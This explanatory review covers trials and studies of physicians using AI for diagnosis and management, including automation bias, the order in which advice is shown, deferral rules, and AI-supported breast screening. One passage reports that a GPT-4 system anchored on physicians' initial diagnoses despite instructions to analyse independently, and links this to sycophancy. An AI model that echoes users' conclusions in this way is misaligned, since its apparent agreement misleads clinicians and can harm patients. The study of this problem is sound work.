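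The final decision can go wrong in two ways. A physician who keeps the diagnosis of reactive arthritis has rejected good advice, which lowers a. If the physician had instead thought of Cogan syndrome and the AI had wrongly proposed another disease, switching to the AI's answer would have been automation bias, which raises b. Automation bias can also occur without disagreement, as when a physician stops looking because the software has flagged nothing.

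The final diagnosis doesn't show whether a physician checked the AI's answer or copied it, because either way the physician would write "Cogan syndrome". To tell the two apart, researchers have to record the physician's first judgement or deliberately include some wrong advice. Asking physicians whether they trust the AI is easier but less informative. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 57 studies measured trust. Of these, 41 used questionnaires or similar self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 measured whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's accuracy.

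### Two trials of an ordinary chatbot

*Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that began much of the recent debate. According to UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?*, 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine worked through written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT Plus, and half used conventional resources such as medical reference sites and Google. The median score was 76.3% with the chatbot and 73.7% without it, but the difference was not significant. The chatbot alone scored more than 92%.

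These percentages are shares of the available points, not of patients diagnosed correctly. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. A physician could therefore lose points by explaining a correct diagnosis too briefly, whereas a chatbot easily writes out its reasons. This may explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

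The physicians could use the chatbot as they liked, while the researchers wrote the prompt for the chatbot when it worked alone. According to UVA Health, the researchers think this prompt may explain part of the chatbot's high score, and that physicians need training in prompting or ready-made prompts. The trial showed that access to an accurate model did not by itself improve physicians' diagnoses, but it could not show whether the physicians asked the wrong questions or ignored good answers.

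In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues found a better result for the physicians. They tested management decisions, such as which test to order, whether to start a treatment and how to weigh its risks. They assigned 46 physicians to GPT-4 plus conventional resources and 46 to conventional resources alone. Each group answered questions about five cases, with information given in stages. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it, but the comparison was too imprecise to exclude a difference of several points in either direction.

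The same kind of chatbot helped with management but not with diagnosis, possibly because a good management answer covers many separate considerations, so a physician can add one from the chatbot without abandoning an earlier conclusion. Changing a diagnosis means admitting that the first one was wrong. Neither trial tested this explanation, and the difference could also come from the cases or the scoring.

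### Whether the AI or the physician goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix the problem by changing how the chatbot worked with the physician. They gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions, without retraining it. The system listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. It could also make a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physician could then question the system.

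The trial enrolled physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, and the analysis covered 70 of them, nearly all in internal medicine. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and decided whether to revise those answers. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases and scoring were the same as in the 2024 diagnosis trial.

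Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. The paper gives the score for the AI alone as 87% in one place and 90% in another. The researchers found no significant difference between the AI alone and either group that saw its analysis, but they scored only 30 of the AI's answers, so they could have missed a modest difference.

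The 75% came from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second. These physicians answered again after seeing the advice, so part of their improvement may come from having a second look at the case. The comparison with the AI-first group doesn't have this problem, because different physicians gave the two sets of answers.

The 3-point advantage in overall score from seeing the AI first could easily be due to chance. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the parts most likely to affect a patient. This is the best randomized evidence here for showing the advice first, but it is one secondary result from an exploratory trial.

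The advice also made some answers worse. Among physicians who saw the AI second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of cases), mostly by a single point out of four. The gains clearly outweighed the losses on this scale, but a lost point can mean anything from a less useful test to a missed emergency. To weigh the benefits against the risks for patients, researchers would also need to know how serious the errors were.

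#### When the physician's answer influences the AI

The AI could also anchor on the physician's answers. Its standing instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but when the physician went first, they were already in its input. A language model generates its reply from its whole input, so the answers could affect its analysis despite the instruction.

After the trial, Everett and colleagues compared 29 AI analyses from each group, matched by case. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of analyses when the AI had seen the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss, although the sample was small and covered only two of the cases.

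When an AI has picked up a diagnosis from the physician, its agreement can mislead the physician. A colleague who independently reaches the same diagnosis gives the physician reason for more confidence. The AI's agreement offers much weaker support, though its reply may look the same. A case that only the AI would have got right can become one that both get wrong, and the physician then cannot recover the correct diagnosis by comparing the two answers, however skilfully.

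Everett and colleagues link the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training can encourage it by rewarding answers that people like. Hospitals could avoid the problem without waiting for less sycophantic models. A program could send the model the case without the physician's answer, store the reply, and only then add the physician's answer for comparison. This would let the physician go first without influencing the AI's initial opinion.

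#### Whether the design caused the improvement

Everett and colleagues attribute the gain over the 2024 trial to the collaborative design, because physicians working without AI scored nearly the same in both trials, as did the AI working alone. The design may well be the reason, but the comparison is between separate trials that also differed in other ways. In the earlier trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The facilitator also began each session of the later trial with a live demonstration. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary chatbot or the customized one would show whether the design caused the gain.

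The design also did not always work as planned. In 10% of the AI-second cases, the system left out the table comparing the two analyses. In another case, it said a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, slightly below the usual threshold. The physician noticed the error, and the AI agreed at once. A physician who had not rechecked the notes could have relied on the false finding.

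### A trial in which software saved time without raising accuracy

The software in the ALLIANCE trial, Prof. Valmed, is a medical language model that received European certification in March 2025. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues reported the trial in a 2026 preprint, which had not been peer reviewed when MedPage Today covered it in September. They recruited 82 physicians from seven institutions and randomly assigned half to use the software. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial registration, the others could use any resource except language models. Each physician had three cases to diagnose: the man with Cogan syndrome, a patient with dermatomyositis (an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin) and one with familial Mediterranean fever (an inherited disease that causes repeated fevers).

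Physicians with the software took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. Their accuracy was practically the same. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the figures before and after each group consulted its resources:

| | Correct first choice, before | Correct first choice, after | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
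| With other resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Physicians who used the software improved their accuracy by 11 points, but the control group, who used other resources, improved just as much. Many studies of medical AI compare a clinician's answers before and after the advice, and this result shows how much of such a gain can come from looking anything up. This is less of a concern for the AI-second group in the trial by Everett and colleagues, because those physicians had consulted conventional resources before giving their first answers.

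The software alone ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of attempts, so a physician who always accepted its first suggestion would have been as accurate as the group that used it. The software may have helped more by suggesting diagnoses to consider. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three choices in 49.2% of cases with the software and 39.2% without it, but this difference was not significant. The trial used only three cases, all of them rare diseases, so it provides little evidence of how the software would perform on typical rheumatology clinic patients.

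The researchers' exploratory analyses suggested that physicians relied on the software too much and seldom too little. In the clinical datasets of Campagner and colleagues, rejecting good advice was the more common error. The two findings are compatible because Prof. Valmed's first choice was wrong two times out of three, which gave physicians many chances to follow bad advice and few to reject good advice. Only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatologists, and the rest may have had little basis for doubting a plausible answer about a disease they did not know.

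Overconfidence was also widespread. After using the software, physicians had an average confidence of 57% in their diagnoses but were right 33% of the time. The control group showed the same pattern, and Yesil Science reports no significant difference in confidence between the groups, so the overconfidence can't clearly be attributed to the software.

A tool that halves the time per case without lowering accuracy could be worth having in a busy clinic, depending on how it saves that time. Physicians lose nothing if the software spares them some searching, but if it leads them to stop thinking sooner, they may miss a later case that they would have got right without it. The equal average accuracy suggests that this second effect was not large in these three cases.

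A related trial had nearly the opposite result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students took longer with a language model than without one (505 seconds per case against 287) but were also more accurate. In the published version of the trial, students with the model outperformed both students without it and the model alone, which is complementarity in the strict sense. The extra time may mean that the students checked the model's suggestions against the case more carefully, but the trials differed in too many ways to tell.

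### What the clinical reviews count as success

Three recent reviews of the clinical evidence seem to disagree about how well clinicians and AI work together. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair rarely achieves full complementarity. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies of language models that met its criteria, and described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. Strong and colleagues reported positive findings in 121 of the 140 studies they reviewed (86%).

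Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each review counted:

| Review | Studies | What counted as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 52 | The clinician with AI is more reliable than the clinician alone, or than both alone | Often better than the clinician, rarely better than both |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | Higher accuracy or scores, less time, better documents | A small gain in scores, no clear gain in accuracy or time |
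| Strong and colleagues | 140 | A favourable result on whatever outcome the study had chosen, including users' acceptance | Favourable in 121 studies |

Strong and colleagues could therefore count a study as positive because clinicians liked the software, even if nobody had measured its accuracy. They acknowledge that the 86% is not an estimate of clinical effectiveness. Only about 86 of the 140 studies directly compared clinicians with and without AI. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. The other 31 could show augmentation but not complementarity.

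Wang and colleagues had little evidence to analyse. Two studies with comparable measures of diagnostic or interpretive accuracy together suggested that clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without one. The 95% interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so it included both a large loss and a large gain. In two other studies, which used combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with AI scored 4.88 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.65 to 9.12), but a further study's result would probably fall in a far wider range, from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. Language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but studies still reported factual errors at about 26% to 36%, measured either as the share of documents containing errors or as an error rate.

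Both Liu and colleagues and Strong and colleagues suggest that less experienced clinicians gain more from AI. This is expected, since clinicians who make more errors leave more for the AI to correct. The larger gain does not mean that they use the advice better, and Strong and colleagues also describe studies in which trainees and non-specialists were more likely to accept wrong advice uncritically. A hospital that gives the tool mainly to junior clinicians may see both the largest average gain and the most errors introduced by the AI.

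Few studies measured what happened to patients. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in the review by Strong and colleagues, four judged effectiveness by clinical outcomes. One was a randomized trial of advice on asthma that recorded patients' attacks and asthma control. Another examined deaths from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. The other two, on imaging the heart's arteries and planning operations, recorded outcomes such as deaths, blood loss and complications. Most of the research is on diagnosis, where studies usually measured whether the clinician gave the right answer.

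A better score in a trial of written cases is still far from a better outcome for a patient. A correct diagnosis does not help when no bed, specialist or treatment is available, and a physician who names the wrong disease may still order the test that reveals the right one. These trials also give the physician the history, examination findings and test results already organized, but gathering them is a large part of diagnosis and probably an area where clinicians know things the AI does not.

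### Explanations, displayed confidence and training

An explanation is useful if it helps the clinician tell the AI's errors from its correct answers, so that the clinician accepts correct advice more often, wrong advice less often, or both. An explanation that only makes the AI more convincing leads the clinician to accept more of both, and it will appear to work as long as the AI is usually right.

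In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how AI advice affects clinicians' diagnoses, giving some clinicians deliberately biased advice. The 457 participants, all working in American hospitals, judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations may have reduced the harm slightly, but the difference could easily be chance.

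The loss from bad advice was several times larger than the gain from good advice. This shows that a clinician's presence is weak protection against a model with a systematic fault. It doesn't mean that AI harms clinicians on balance, because a biased model is wrong far more often than one a hospital would knowingly buy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review this and other research in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* and warn that explanations can create a false sense of security about a flawed model.

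Other studies are more encouraging. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or the communication of uncertainty. In 38 of them, researchers reported that explanations such as highlighted regions, similar past cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret or the diagnosis more accurate. In 22, including some of the 38, certain formats added mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the AI too much. In one experiment that varied whether the advice was right, as Jabbour and colleagues had done, clinicians with explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

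The format probably matters because a clinician can check some explanations and not others. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model's output but not how the model interpreted it, and the diagnosis can be wrong even when the highlight is in the right place. A clinician can check a statement that the patient has a fever against the chart in seconds. A critique that names the findings a diagnosis leaves unexplained, such as hearing loss in a supposed case of reactive arthritis, also gives the clinician something to test. This would also fit Berger and colleagues' suggestion that explanations help mainly when people receive feedback. No clinical trial with planted errors seems to have compared these formats directly.

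Displaying the AI's confidence is a simpler remedy, but it depends on calibration, meaning that about 70% of the answers the AI gives with 70% confidence are right. Clinicians can use a calibrated figure to see which cases deserve a closer look, but an uncalibrated one can be worse than none because it makes a guess look precise. Even with an accurate display, clinicians still need to know how reliable their own judgment is. If physicians in ALLIANCE were right only a third of the time when they were 57% confident, their higher confidence would have been a poor reason to overrule software that correctly reported 50% confidence. Everett and colleagues suggest considering both the clinician's and the AI's confidence when combining their opinions, but their system did not do this.

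Researchers most often propose training as the remedy when clinicians use AI poorly. In 35 of the 140 studies reviewed by Strong and colleagues, researchers identified training or a proper introduction to the tool as a condition for using it well. Studies that specifically taught clinicians about the tool, its explanations and its uncertainty reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices. Much of this evidence comes from studies that did not isolate the effect of training, so it is unclear how much training helps.

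The content of the training probably matters more than its length. Lessons in writing prompts can improve the advice but don't help a physician judge it. General warnings that AI makes mistakes may lower both a and b, making clinicians more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad. Practice on cases where the AI is sometimes wrong, with the correct answers revealed afterwards, comes closest to teaching the skill that the comparison requires. The errors in the practice cases would need to resemble the tool's real errors, and the hospital would have to repeat the training when an update changed them.

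### Whether the clinician should answer first

Campagner and colleagues recommend asking for the clinician's judgement before showing the AI's, to prevent anchoring on the advice. But Liu and colleagues found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they first judged the case alone, and the trial by Everett and colleagues tended towards the same result. The studies seem to conflict because the order affects two kinds of error, and the balance between them depends on the AI.

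A clinician who has already recorded an answer is less likely to change it in response to advice, good or bad, so answering first lowers both a and b. For example, a might be 0.4 and b 0.15 when the clinician answers first, and 0.8 and 0.5 when the AI answers first. These values are invented, but the first pair is close to those observed for clinicians in several of the datasets from Campagner and colleagues.

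We can apply them to two AIs, with a clinician who scores 80% alone in both situations. The stronger is the original AI from the worked example. Out of 100 cases, only the AI is right in 15 and only the clinician is right in 10. With the weaker AI, only the AI is right in 5 cases, only the clinician is right in 20, and both are right in 60.

| | AI alone | Clinician answers first | AI answers first |
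|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI | 85% | 84.5% | 87% |
| Weaker AI | 65% | 79% | 74% |

With the stronger AI, clinicians who see its answer first outperform it, while those who judge the case first fall just short of it. With the weaker AI, seeing its answer first leads to five fewer correct decisions in every 100. Experiments with a good AI will therefore tend to favour showing the advice early, while those with planted errors will tend to favour an independent judgement first. Both results can be valid for the conditions tested.

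In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's own analysis shifted towards the physician's answer when the physician answered first, so the two groups did not receive advice of the same quality. Some or all of the advantage of the AI-first order may therefore come from more independent advice rather than from physicians' greater willingness to accept it. Older tools that only read an image do not have this problem, because they never see the clinician's opinion. The comparison by Liu and colleagues has a different weakness, because studies that used different orders may also have differed in their tasks, tools and clinicians.

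Whether a hospital should have clinicians make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice depends on how the AI and those clinicians perform on the task. If local validation shows that the AI is clearly more accurate and its errors are not systematic, requiring clinicians to answer first will probably lead them to reject more good advice than bad. The requirement is worthwhile when the AI is new to the hospital, performs worse than the clinicians, or is suspected of failing on some group of patients.

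Unless clinicians record that first judgement, a hospital cannot work out a or b, and so cannot tell whether they are checking the AI or merely agreeing with it. The hospital could ask for a first judgement on a random sample of cases, generating the AI's answer separately and withholding it until the clinician had finished. Most patients would then get whichever order works better, and the sample would show when that order had stopped working.

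## Dividing cases between clinicians and machines

When an AI advises on every case, the result depends on how well each clinician tells its good answers from its bad ones. A hospital can partly avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance which cases the AI will settle, which a clinician will settle, and what happens when both have judged the same case. Most of the evidence on such divisions comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists examine every mammogram independently, and a further review settles the doubtful ones. Such a programme could reassign either or both of the two human readings each woman receives.

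| Arrangement | What the AI does | What clinicians do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Sorts cases by risk | Read every case, but give high-risk cases more readings or read them sooner |
| Second reader | Gives one of the two opinions | One reads each case, and others settle disagreements |
| Additional reader | Flags cases after the usual readings | Read every case as before, then review the flagged ones |
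| Clearing low-risk cases | Issues the normal result | Read only the remaining cases |
| Deferral | Decides the cases it is expected to handle better | Decide the rest |
| Pooling | Gives an independent opinion | Give independent opinions, which a fixed rule combines with the AI's |

A programme can combine several of these approaches. Triage changes how much human attention a case gets, whereas clearing and deferral give some patients a result that no clinician has checked.

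### The deferral rule

Under deferral, the AI passes a case to the clinician when:

AI's expected error > clinician's expected error + cost of the clinician's time

To decide which cases an AI should pass to a clinician, a hospital has to measure review time and errors in the same unit. If it would spend up to 100 minutes of a clinician's time to avoid one error, a five-minute review is equivalent to 0.05 errors. The AI should then pass a case to the clinician only if its own chance of being wrong is more than 5 percentage points higher than the clinician's.

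Suppose 1,000 cases fall into three groups:

| Group | Cases | AI error rate | Clinician error rate | AI errors | Clinician errors | Errors with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 700 | 1% | 3% | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| Uncertain | 200 | 30% | 15% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| High risk | 100 | 5% | 8% | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 72 | 59 | 42 |

Only the uncertain group meets the condition. If the AI refers those 200 cases to the clinician and decides the other 800, the total falls to 42 errors, fewer than the AI or the clinician makes alone. This achieves complementarity without the clinician having to decide whether to believe the AI. The 200 reviews take 1,000 minutes and prevent 30 errors, or about 33 minutes per error prevented. Reviewing the low-risk cases as well would take another 3,500 minutes and add 14 errors.

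The example counts all errors equally, which could be a serious mistake in the low-risk group. Suppose the AI's 7 errors there are all missed cancers, while the clinician's 21 are 2 missed cancers and 19 false alarms. If the hospital considers a missed cancer as bad as ten false alarms, the AI's errors are equivalent to 70 false alarms and the clinician's to 39. Leaving time aside, the clinician would then be the better choice for the low-risk group, even though the AI looked strongest there.

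#### When clinicians see only the hard cases

The clinician's 15% error rate on uncertain cases was measured while the clinician was reading all 1,000. A day made up entirely of difficult cases may be more tiring, and a radiologist who rarely sees a normal scan may get worse at recognising one. If the error rate rises, the benefit of deferral shrinks quickly:

| Clinician's error rate on the 200 uncertain cases | Total errors with deferral |
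|---|---|
| 15% | 42 |
| 20% | 52 |
| 23.5% | 59, the same as the clinician alone |
| 30% | 72, the same as the AI alone |

Clinicians could also do better on these cases, since they would have more time for each. There is little evidence either way. Kristina Lång, the radiologist who led the largest trial of AI in breast screening, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that researchers are still studying how AI affects radiologists' reading of low-risk and high-risk examinations. Until they know more, a hospital that adopts deferral should measure its clinicians' accuracy again on the cases deferred to them.

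### How a system learns when to defer

A program that divides cases between clinicians and machines has to estimate from past cases whether the clinician or the machine is more likely to be right, because real cases don't arrive sorted into groups with known error rates. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which proposes an answer, together with a "rejector", which decides whether to use that answer or pass the case to the expert. Training requires the input for each past case, such as an image, along with the correct answer and the expert's decision.

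During training, passing a case to the expert is one more possible answer. The program is rewarded for the correct diagnosis and, if the expert got that case right, for passing. Training the classifier together with the component that decides when to pass lets the classifier specialize in the cases it will keep, because its mistakes on the others don't affect the final diagnosis.

Standard training methods cannot directly minimise the number of wrong final decisions, because that number changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute and prove that it is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best rule for the original problem. Later work added the expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a fixed penalty β for asking the expert and adds a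 penalty α if the expert is wrong. Setting α to 1 and β to 0.05 gives the rule in the example.

A hospital that buys a finished AI product usually can't retrain it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which leaves the product unchanged. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It then estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more reliable at each level of the score. It doesn't need the images, but without them it can't distinguish between two patients with the same score, even if one has a condition that the AI handles badly.

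On past mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC improved results with three of the five commercial AI systems they tested. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical, and no clinician worked with CoDoC during these tests. The clinicians' decisions came from ordinary caseloads, so the results depend on clinicians being just as accurate on the cases CoDoC chose for them.

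The data needed to divide cases between clinicians and machines are hard to collect. Clinicians must have made each decision before seeing the AI's answer. The correct answer must be known even for patients whom everyone called healthy, which in cancer screening means following them for years. Because fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have a detected cancer, even a large archive may contain few cancers at a given score. An average over many clinicians can also misrepresent the performance of the one on duty. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the related problem of experts who change over time.

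The rule can also stop working when the patients or the software change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. The scores differed from those in the earlier data, so the threshold needed recalibrating. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of another AI in Norway. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A hospital that sends top-scoring cases to a second radiologist would change which women get a second reading just by installing an update.

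### AI as a second or additional reader

The simplest way to use AI in double reading is to replace one radiologist with it. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, compared the decisions of one radiologist plus AI with those of two radiologists for the same women. The radiologist and AI found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). In a simulation on 115,973 British mammograms, replacing the second reader with Google's AI cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%.

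Keeping both radiologists and adding AI is more cautious but saves no reading. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) found that using a commercial AI to flag cases for another review after double reading could detect 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), its radiologists did not see the AI's results during their own readings, and a high AI score sent a case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. The AI's results therefore could not influence the first two readings, but the people at the meeting still had to decide whether to act on them.

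### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for triage comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, software that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

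Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the effects on detection and workload:

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |

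The number of readings fell by 44.2%, and the detection rate rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, so there were almost no additional false alarms. Radiologists probably saved less than 44% of their time, though, because the readings that triage removes are mostly of easy cases.

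Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that women benefit, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Detecting these cancers, known as overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. These cancers were either missed at screening or grew quickly afterwards.

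Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and it narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. There were fewer in the trial, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The trial shows that the AI arrangement was not much worse on this measure while using far fewer readings, but it does not establish that it was better.

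Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next round. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but this doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind, because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success (338 out of 338 + 82 in the AI group). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

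Several details suggest that overdiagnosis is not the whole explanation. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, and none were low-grade. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These comparisons were descriptive, so they are encouraging but not conclusive. Results from the next screening round would help, because if AI-supported screening is finding dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear in that round.

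MASAI tested case sorting and the marking of suspicious areas together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot establish complementarity. The results support using fewer radiologist readings per woman, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to do so. At least one person still read every woman's mammogram, and Gommers told AJMC that the results do not support replacing clinicians.

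### PRAIM and the clearing of low-risk cases

The PRAIM study followed AI in everyday use at 12 German screening sites, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five makers. Of the 461,818 women whom Eisemann and colleagues analysed, 260,739 had their mammograms read by at least one radiologist using Vara MG, a program from the German company Vara. The program tagged 56.7% of all examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the program showed an alert, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

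This is close to deferral, except that radiologists still read every case. The program classified examinations as normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and left the rest unclassified. The safety net let radiologists form their own judgement first, which limits automation bias. They saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were for cancers.

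After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same. More than half of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could have been due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater worry here than in MASAI, where most of the additional cancers were invasive.

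The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose when to use the program. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the others. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis and weight the examinations to make the groups comparable. Their checks, including a simulated placebo that showed almost no effect, make the result more credible, but it is still weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

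Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations. The programme would have needed 56.7% fewer readings. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher. In the AI group, only 20 of the 1,679 detected cancers had a normal tag.

Those figures make automatic clearing look better than it is in two ways. Normal-tagged examinations were already quick to read, averaging 39 seconds against 67 for the others, so skipping them would have saved only about 43% of the reading time. The 20 cancers also include only those that a radiologist caught despite the tag, and cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed will appear only in the follow-up. In the AI group, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations, compared with 2.3 in the control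 group. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, but the difference would fit with the tag making some radiologists look less carefully.

In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), an AI scored 13,896 examinations from 1 to 10. Clearing those with scores of 1 to 5 would have removed 58% of the examinations without cancer and missed 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found, or 1.6%. Another 74 cancers with scores in this range were interval cancers, which the radiologists had also missed. Whether a programme should accept these missed cancers depends partly on how it uses the time saved. If radiologists use it to find more cancers among the remaining women, or to shorten the wait for a biopsy, patients could be better off overall, though the women whose cancers the AI cleared would not benefit.

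### Pooling independent diagnoses

In pooling, each clinician and AI system answers without seeing the others' answers, and a fixed rule combines them, so nobody decides in advance who should handle a case. Zöller, Berger and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025). They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals and trainees, and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had already submitted. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for the same cases.

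The researchers first used a standard medical vocabulary to match different names for the same disease. They then gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied those points by a weight for the past accuracy of the list's source, and added up the results across lists. Suppose two physicians and a model each have a weight of 1 and put different diagnoses first, but all three put lupus second. Each first choice gets 1 point and lupus gets 1.5, so lupus ranks first in the combined list although it was second on every individual list.

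For each of the five models, combining its list with one physician's gave better results than either list alone, even though four of the models outperformed the average physician. The five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians, and adding physicians improved that result. Larger mixed groups generally did even better.

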